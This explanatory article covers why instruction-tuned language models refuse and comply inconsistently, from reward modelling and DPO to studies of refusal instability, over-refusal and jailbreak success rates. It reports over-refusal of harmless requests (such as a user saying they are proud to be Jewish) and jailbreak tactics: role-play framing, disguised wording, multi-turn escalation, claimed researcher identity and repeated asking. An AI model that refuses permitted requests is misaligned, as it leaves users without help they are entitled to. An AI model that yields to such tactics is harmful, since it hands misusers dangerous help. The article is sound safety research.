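# Why instruction-tuned language models refuse and comply inconsistently: reward errors and jailbreak prompts

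## How does a model learn when to answer and when to refuse?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, such as requests for help with a serious crime. This further training is called instruction tuning. Some authors use the term only for the first step, in which the model imitates example answers. Others include training on people's preferences between answers, which also affects when the model refuses.

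The same assistant may refuse a harmless question, answer a dangerous one, or change its decision when a user rephrases or repeats the request. One explanation is reward misspecification. Developers train the model with a numerical reward that a second model has learned from human judgements, and this reward is misspecified when it scores a response above one that better fits what the developers intended. Another explanation is that users write jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a model do what its safety training should have prevented. The two explanations may describe the same fault, and judging whether they do requires some knowledge of how each training step changes the model's probabilities.

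### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting it to give more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. A model fresh from pretraining tends to continue the text of a question instead of answering it. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, receives an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with executive orders, a gambling law and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops.

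Pretraining does not label any requests as ones to decline. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out more generally that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, whose sequence of training steps became the standard outline for instruction tuning.

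The first of those steps is imitation. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and, as Lambert explains, developers leave the prompt out of the score so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict users' questions.

At this stage, refusals are included among the example answers the model learns from. *STAR-S* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, shows how developers can select such examples automatically. A model generates reasoning and responses, and a separate moderation model keeps a sample only if the response refuses a harmful query or complies with a benign one. It discards samples that show over-refusal (refusing a harmless request) or harmful compliance (giving unsafe content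 in answer to a request the model should have declined). The quality of the selection depends on the moderation model, since any response it wrongly approves stays in the data.

Imitation training makes a given response more probable, token by token, but provides no direct signal about which responses to avoid. An example of a polite refusal to a dangerous question does not teach the model that a detailed answer would be worse, or that refusing a similar but innocent question would be a mistake.

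So developers also collect comparisons. For InstructGPT, trained contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and picked different winners in more than a quarter of judgements. Ouyang and colleagues considered this level of agreement high for a task this complex.

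Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors labeling InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what they really cared about. They left the harder design decisions to later work. InstructGPT is an early system, but it shows that a preference dataset contains a policy on refusals, whether or not anyone wrote it down, and that this policy need not match the standard by which the same developers later judge the model.

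### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison records which of two responses was preferred. To train on comparisons, developers need a score for any response, including those no human has seen. They get this score from a reward model, which is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned language model with its output layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a given prompt and response.

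The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a refusal has a reward of 1.2 and a full answer has a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the refusal 73% of the time.

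Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded judgements probable. The penalty for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the contractor preferred the refusal and about 1.31 if the contractor preferred the answer. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

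The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would therefore predict the same 73%, and adding a constant to every score for one prompt would change none of the predictions. A reward of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

Reward models match human preferences only loosely. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The contractors disagreed often enough that no reward model could have done much better on this data. Later reward models score far higher on standard tests but remain fragile. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) shows a leading one reversing its preference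 after a change of a few words.

### Training the policy against the reward

The last step uses the reward to change the language model itself. Researchers call the language model the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability it gives to response $y$ when the prompt is $x$. In each episode, the policy receives a prompt and produces a whole response, which the reward model scores. An algorithm then shifts probability towards responses with high scores. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts in this step, and no human labelled the responses.

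Left alone, such an algorithm would go wherever the reward model gives high scores, including to strange responses on which the reward model is simply mistaken. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reward training. The objective is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

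averaged over the training prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when policy and reference model agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between them: a large $\beta$ holds the policy close to the reference model, a small one lets it chase reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

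Developers in 2026 still use these steps, along with many others. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a recent open example, a complete recipe from Amazon for a model of 106 billion parameters. It begins with imitation on about nine million examples and continues through seven stages of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The early stages use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code works. Reward from learned preferences comes last, because Chang and colleagues consider it the most open to gaming and want to train the policy on it as briefly as possible. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than controlled comparisons. Their main results table covers instruction following, reasoning, coding, search and tool use, but does not include a measure of refusal.

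Lambert writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outside researchers have to infer from behaviour why ChatGPT or Claude refuses a particular request.

### What the reward does to the probabilities

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

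Each response's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is the sum of those products over all possible responses, so it depends only on the prompt.

Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective shows why this is the solution. For a given prompt, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

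Suppose a model can only refuse or answer a request, the reference model refuses 20% of the time, and the rewards are still 1.2 for refusing and 0.2 for answering. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy refuses 99.98% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it refuses 65% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it refuses only 40% of the time, so it usually answers even though refusing has the higher reward. Ranking the responses correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will reliably choose the better one, because its choice also depends on the size of the reward difference, the value of $\beta$ and how often the reference model refuses.

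Real training only approximates this solution. The number of possible responses is astronomically large, nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, and training stops after a finite number of steps. Still, the formula is useful because it also runs in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses. This leaves the implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, refusal rose from 20% to 65%, an implicit reward of 1.18, and answering fell from 80% to 35%, an implicit reward of −0.82. Multiplying the difference of 2 by $\beta$ gives the original reward difference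 of 1.

(Papers differ on whether $\beta$ belongs in the definition. Rafailov and colleagues keep it in. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, leave it out, which changes the scale and not the ranking.)

Xie and colleagues stress that this reading applies to any model fine-tuned from a reference model, whatever the method. An outsider with access to both models' probabilities can compute the implicit reward without a reward model, and the paper's measure of misspecification is a gap between two such values. When a model has been trained through imitation and several kinds of reward, however, its implicit reward summarises all of that training. It is the reward for which the finished model would be optimal, and developers may never have written down or trained anything like it.

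Rafailov and colleagues turned the same algebra into a training method, direct preference optimisation or DPO. They put the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward model's score, which leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

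where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. Developers can now train on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no need to sample new responses along the way. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and the formula gives each response an even chance of winning. Training then raises the winner relative to the loser, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks the wrong way round.

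DPO and similar methods raise the probability of the preferred response only relative to the rejected one. According to Lambert, they often lower the probability of both and simply lower the rejected one's more, so the freed probability goes to responses that nobody compared. He also reports that reinforcement learning against a reward tends to do slightly better than DPO in controlled tests, but that developers of leading models still use DPO because it is simple. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also cites its simplicity, along with more stable training. The choice of method affects refusals less than one might think, because DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, including any errors in them.

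### Four ways to be inconsistent

After these steps, a refusal is a response like any other, with a probability that depends on the prompt. The steps don't give the model a rule that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden, so it can behave in four kinds of contradictory ways.

Before a response can be called an over-refusal or harmful compliance, someone has to decide whether the request was harmless. That is easy for a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. It is harder for a question about the lethal dose of a common medicine, because a nurse and a person in crisis might type the same words.

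A decision flip is a change between refusing, partly answering and answering, and an observer can detect one without judging which decision was right. A flip on resampling happens when the same prompt, sent twice, gets different decisions. Assistants normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so we should expect these flips unless one decision has a probability close to 1. In the toy case, the policy that refuses 65% of the time would give different decisions in about 46% of pairs of attempts, and the policy that refuses 99.98% of the time would do so in fewer than one pair in a thousand.

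A flip on rewording happens when a model answers one phrasing of a request and refuses another. Randomness can cause this, but the formulas show another cause. Every comparison in the training data is between two responses to the same prompt, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. No term in the loss requires the policy to treat a prompt and its paraphrase alike. Any consistency across wordings comes from generalisation, which happens when the model has learned to represent the two phrasings similarly.

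Models show the same weakness with instructions that have nothing to do with safety. For example, a model may keep to a word limit when the user phrases it one way and ignore it when the user phrases it another way. Even after a training stage devoted to exact constraints, Chang and colleagues' model satisfied only 77.8% of the prompts in IFBench, a test of such constraints, up from 63.8% before. These scores don't measure the effect of rewording a prompt, but they show that following instructions is a matter of degree.

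A jailbreak prompt deliberately exploits the same freedom. In the newspaper article *Explained*, Kumari writes that jailbreaks target a gap between two trained tendencies, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Some jailbreaks present the request as fiction or role-play, others disguise its wording, and others approach it gradually over several exchanges. A successful jailbreak produces harmful compliance, often through a flip on rewording, in which the model answers a request it would have refused if asked plainly. Harmful compliance can also occur without a jailbreak, when the model answers a direct request. Citing Microsoft, Kumari adds that an attempt that fails once may give a different result when the user modifies or repeats it. Some apparent jailbreaks may therefore succeed more because the model generated a new response than because the wording was clever.

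### The model and the filter

People who use a commercial assistant rarely interact with the model alone. The company may add external filters, which are separate classifiers that inspect the prompt, the response or both, and can block either one regardless of what the model would do. Kumari mentions Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which examine both prompts and responses. She also describes a system OpenAI is developing that monitors signals inside the model while it generates a response and can interrupt it partway.

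A user who sees a refusal usually cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter held back a full answer. The difference matters for any claim about reward because the equations above describe only the policy. A filter has its own training data, threshold and mistakes, none of which show up in the implicit reward. An over-cautious filter can make a product refuse harmless questions that the model would have answered well, and a good filter can hide the fact that the policy is easy to jailbreak. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave out such filters and observe the policy directly. When they test a finished product, they measure the model and filter together, and the company can change the filter between tests without retraining the model.

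## How often do models contradict themselves?

One way to measure inconsistency is to send a model the same request many times and count how often its decision changes. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, did this with four small open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 12B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Larsen ran them directly and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company usually places before a user's message), so the results describe the models and not a commercial product built around them.

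### Twenty answers to the same request

Larsen gave each model 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the full HarmBench set has 400 requests on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, and the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to them. Larsen used only the plain requests, so jailbreak wording can't explain any of the inconsistency.

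Each model answered each prompt under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and changing it amounts to asking again. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If a model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

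Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token even more probable. Suppose the model is choosing between two first tokens, and the one that opens a refusal has a probability of 90% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7 that becomes 96%, and at 0.3 it becomes 99.9%. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

The experiment produced 70,080 responses. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each one as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen then calculated a Safety Stability Index for each prompt $p$:

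$$\mathrm{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$ and $N$ is 20. In words, the index is the share of responses that received the most common label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, which gives an index of 0.50. A prompt that always gets the same decision has an index of 1, even if the decision is always to comply, so the index measures consistency and not safety. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree.

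| Model | Prompts with any flip | Unstable prompts | Responses that were refusals | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Each model flipped its decision at least once on 18 to 28% of the prompts. A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to its consistency here. Qwen 3 refused the most and flipped on the most prompts, while Gemma refused the least and flipped on the fewest.

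The flip rate depends on the number of samples per prompt, because a single odd response out of 20 is enough to count. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time and otherwise answers it. Five samples would include both decisions 23% of the time, and 20 samples would include both 64% of the time. With 100 samples per prompt, Larsen would probably have found more flips. The last two columns of the table use only five samples per prompt, so they aren't directly comparable with the first. The share of unstable prompts depends less on the number of samples, and for these models it is between 7 and 12%.

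Averaged over the four models, the flip rate across five seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. But consistency hardly changed for most prompts. The average index within a temperature fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, and Kendall's W, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.038. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests this may be because the models wrote less coherent text at that setting.

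### Flips at temperature zero, and the judges

The answers to 5 to 12% of prompts flipped even at temperature 0, where a model should give the same answer every time. Part of the cause is that graphics processors make tiny rounding errors that can vary from run to run. When two tokens are almost tied, these errors can change which one the model picks, and therefore all the text that follows. Llama 3.1 gave identical text across all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5.

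Some of the flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Larsen ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were also random samples. Haiku gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts where all five of Qwen 2.5's responses were identical, and on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If Haiku gave mixed labels at the same rate on all 876 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81. This extrapolation is rough, because prompts with identical responses may not be typical, but it makes Qwen 2.5's flip rate at temperature 0 hard to rely on. Larsen could not run the same check on Gemma or on Qwen 3, which has the highest flip rate at temperature 0.

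Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses. That sounds high, but both judges called most responses refusals, and they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each judge had handed out labels at random, at its own usual rates. Here $p_e$ is about 0.71, which gives a kappa of 0.62. Larsen describes this as substantial agreement.

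The judges agree less on the responses that matter most. At least one judge labelled 3,453 responses as full compliance, but both did so for only 1,417 of them, or 41%. In 940 cases Haiku labelled a response as full compliance and Llama 70B labelled it a refusal, a disagreement too large to be explained by where each judge draws the line for a partial answer.

Larsen checked how much the measured inconsistency depends on the judge and the labels. With Llama 70B as the judge, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% instead of 27.3%. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this filter may also remove real inconsistency, and it keeps any mistakes that the judges share. When partial answers are counted as refusals, the average flip rate over the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. This last figure is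 probably the most useful in the study for anyone worried about misuse, because it means that a typical model in this group sometimes answered in full and sometimes did not on about one harmful prompt in nine.

### Where the wavering is concentrated

Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword. The 112 prompts about copyrighted material had an average index of 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. The average index was 0.862 for the 118 hacking prompts and 0.822 for the 30 misinformation prompts, and about a fifth of the prompts in each category were unstable. None of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable.

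These figures imply that copyright accounts for most of the instability. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 100 (89.3%) were unstable, and the highest share Larsen gives for any model is 14.3%, or about 125 of all 876 prompts. The breakdown is only approximate. Copyright, hacking and misinformation alone add up to about 132 unstable prompts, which is more than 125, so some prompts may have matched the keywords for more than one category. Even so, removing the copyright requests would leave a few dozen unstable prompts among more than 700.

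This makes the overall result less alarming than it would be if a quarter of all dangerous requests were decided by chance. Developers, lawyers and the people who label training data may well disagree about whether a model should recite a song lyric, and a model's inconsistent answers may reflect that disagreement. But about a fifth of the hacking prompts were also unstable, and the developers' intentions there are presumably clearer.

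Larsen also found that prompts with a higher rate of full compliance were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, and took this as a sign that models waver on borderline requests. Part of that correlation follows from the definition of the index. These models refuse most of the prompts every time, so a prompt that gets even a few full answers will have a lower index than most others. The wording of a prompt had only weak effects. Prompts with openly alarming words such as "bomb" had slightly more stable decisions, and requests of several sentences had slightly less stable ones.

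Most safety tests sample each prompt once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority decision of all 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. When the temperature was fixed and the standard was the majority decision across five seeds, a single response matched it in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one sample at temperature 0 and three or more at higher temperatures. That is enough to find out what a model usually does, but not whether it ever complies. Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs produced at least one compliant response. Larsen estimates that in half of those 454 pairs, a person who kept asking could expect a full answer within about two tries.

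These results come from four small models, with five seeds per temperature, and no human checked the labels. Larsen leaves open whether models of 70 billion parameters or more behave the same way.

### Refusing too much and too little at once

Resampling detects when a model responds inconsistently to the same request, but a model that responds consistently can still refuse harmless requests and comply with dangerous ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models for both errors. They collected over 7.1 million responses using greedy decoding, the setting at which a single response is most representative according to Larsen's figures. Two judge models sorted the responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that a model refused, and the harmful compliance rate is the share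 of toxic prompts to which it gave unsafe content.

Their prompts came from four benchmarks, and the two best suited to over-refusal are XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe, so a model does badly if it reacts to words such as "kill" or if it answers everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page gives its size as 450 items and marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. OR-Bench contains borderline prompts that are harmless but look like unsafe instructions. In one example, Llama-3-8B refuses to help a user make a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech.

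The Stanford page also includes an analysis of 81 models' results on XSTest, using the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that a model handles an item correctly is $\sigma(\theta - z)$, where $\theta$ is the model's overall ability and $z$ is the item's difficulty. On results held back from the fitting, this formula ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time. So a model's mistakes are fairly predictable from its overall score and from how other models handle the same prompt. The formula would do much worse if over-refusals were mostly random.

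Al Hasan and Biswas found very different combinations of the two errors. These are the rates on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing benign prompts and the rate of giving unsafe answers to toxic ones was −0.032, which is practically zero. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B seem to sit at opposite ends of a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but Qwen-2.5-7B and Airavata don't fit that pattern. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely made either error, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused two benign prompts in five and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones.

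Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides "essentially no information" about how it handles harmful prompts. That is a little strong for 21 data points. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off could exist without showing up in this audit. Qwen-2.5-7B avoids the trade-off, however, so it isn't inevitable, at least on these prompts.

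The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign prompts on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on BOLD, a set of harmless prompts about demographic groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance varied more, from almost 30% on OR-Bench to at most 0.59% for any targeted group on ToxiGen, a collection of hate speech. As in Larsen's study, the judges were less reliable on one of the two measures. The audit's two judges gave similar figures for over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance.

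Some of the inconsistency depends on which group a prompt mentions. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata refused often, but still produced unsafe content for 8.99% of the toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and any model in the audit.

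Rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance change little within a model family. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal on ToxiGen went from 6.62% to 8.61% and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, while over-refusal stayed low across several generations of Qwen models. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that post-training objectives, meaning what a developer rewards during instruction tuning, affect these rates more than architecture or size does. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training of any model. Models from one company also tend to share pretraining data and many other features, and the differences between the Llama and Qwen families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). A proper test would compare copies of one pretrained model given different safety training.

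### Commercial models

Most people use larger models than these, through a company's own service. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that covers 56 commercial and open-weight models. The index combines versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which measures whether models still refuse when someone applies common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. If the score left out the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

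Two design choices limit what the index can show about inconsistency. First, Artificial Analysis restricted it to harms that nearly everyone condemns and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. That makes the scoring cleaner, but if Larsen's results carry over to larger models, the test omits the decisions on which models waver most. Second, Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services but ran open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. A refusal from a proprietary model may therefore come from an external filter, while a refusal from an open-weight model comes from the model itself. This is a sensible way to find out what a determined misuser could get from each, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison of how well the developers trained the models to refuse.

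One of the public components gives a different impression of the trade-off from the 21-model audit. For the original version of the test, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, had experts write 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each with a benign counterpart. They scored models from 0 to 100 on risk and on over-refusal, and singled out four results:

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal |
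|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

The models' order on one measure is exactly the reverse of their order on the other. But the researchers chose these four results as illustrations, so they can't settle the matter, and developers have long since replaced the models. Still, both studies might be right. Several models in the audit gave almost no unsafe answers, so that rate had little room to vary with the other. FORTRESS uses harder prompts, which experts wrote to get past a model's safeguards, and on those a developer may have to choose which rate to keep low.

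### The same request in other words

To measure how often rewording changes a model's decision, a researcher has to keep the meaning of a request fixed and change its form. Artificial Analysis does this for ordinary decisions with AA-Symmetry, part of a separate index of decision-making. The test checks whether a model's choice stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. XSTest instead keeps the form similar and changes the meaning. For harmful requests, the closest measurements come from tests that change what the user claims or let the user continue after a refusal.

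Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers. The organisation concludes that a user's claimed purpose seems to affect the outcome more than the request itself.

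Not every difference of this type is a contradiction. Developers may well want a model to tell a toxicologist more than a stranger, and a stated purpose is part of the request. But the model cannot check the claim, and anyone can make it. The same article also reports the more alarming result that all but two of the 134 models gave out useful information, but a model could fail this test and still refuse most requests. A model that gives usable help 1% of the time would almost certainly do so at least once in 627 requests, and the article's wording suggests that one such answer was enough to fail a model. The count also included 13 models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, all of which failed.

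Cisco's researchers tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent for single prompts to nearly 25% in conversations. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro it rose from about 18% to 73%, and for Anthropic's Claude models from a few per cent to between 11 and 16%.

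A conversation gives the attacker several chances, so some of this increase may come from simply asking again, an effect Larsen measured without any attack. The published rates do not separate that effect from the effect of the attack. Extra chances can't fully explain the difference between the two tests, though, because Amazon's three Nova models had lower rates in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. More than half of the 15 models differed by at least 15 percentage points between the two tests, so a ranking based on one would mislead a buyer who cared about the other.

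Newer models do better on some tests of this kind. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, about 50 attempts at the 1.4% rate would give an even chance of at least one success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured the cost of breaking models' safeguards and reported a wide gap between models from the same summer. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300.

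A model's safety can depend on its settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast can run with or without a reasoning step before it responds. Without the step, attacks in conversation succeeded 88% of the time, the worst result in Cisco's study. Help Net Security reports that turning the step on cut the rate roughly in half, and that the step is off by default.

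## Where does a learned reward depart from what its designers wanted?

A model that follows its reward perfectly will still refuse or answer the wrong requests if the reward is wrong. Outsiders can seldom check the rewards behind commercial assistants. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model. Researchers therefore test open ones, mostly those ranked highest on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses to a prompt the higher score.

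Two reward models from the developer Skywork and one called QRM-Llama3.1-8B appear in four of the five studies below, so those studies are less independent than they look. All three models date from 2024, before Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues published a successor benchmark, RewardBench 2, in 2025.

### What the people who judge responses want

Even a reward model that predicted human judgements exactly would go wrong if the people judging wanted something different from what the developer wanted. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how users react when an assistant refuses or answers a request that someone could misuse. The 480 participants, recruited in the United States, each saw eight neutrally worded prompts and imagined a harmless motive for half of them and a malicious one for the other half. Someone asking how vaccines work, for example, might be a medical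 student with an assignment or a speechwriter who plans to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written five responses to each prompt in advance. A direct refusal simply declines, an explained refusal adds the reason, and a redirection declines and offers something related. Partial compliance gives general information without usable detail, and doesn't mention that it leaves anything out. Full compliance answers the question. Participants rated each response they saw on several seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The published regression coefficients imply roughly these averages for satisfaction, if the groups were equal in size:

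| Response | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People who imagined a malicious motive still liked full compliance best. They also rated it the most ethical response, at about 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for a direct refusal.

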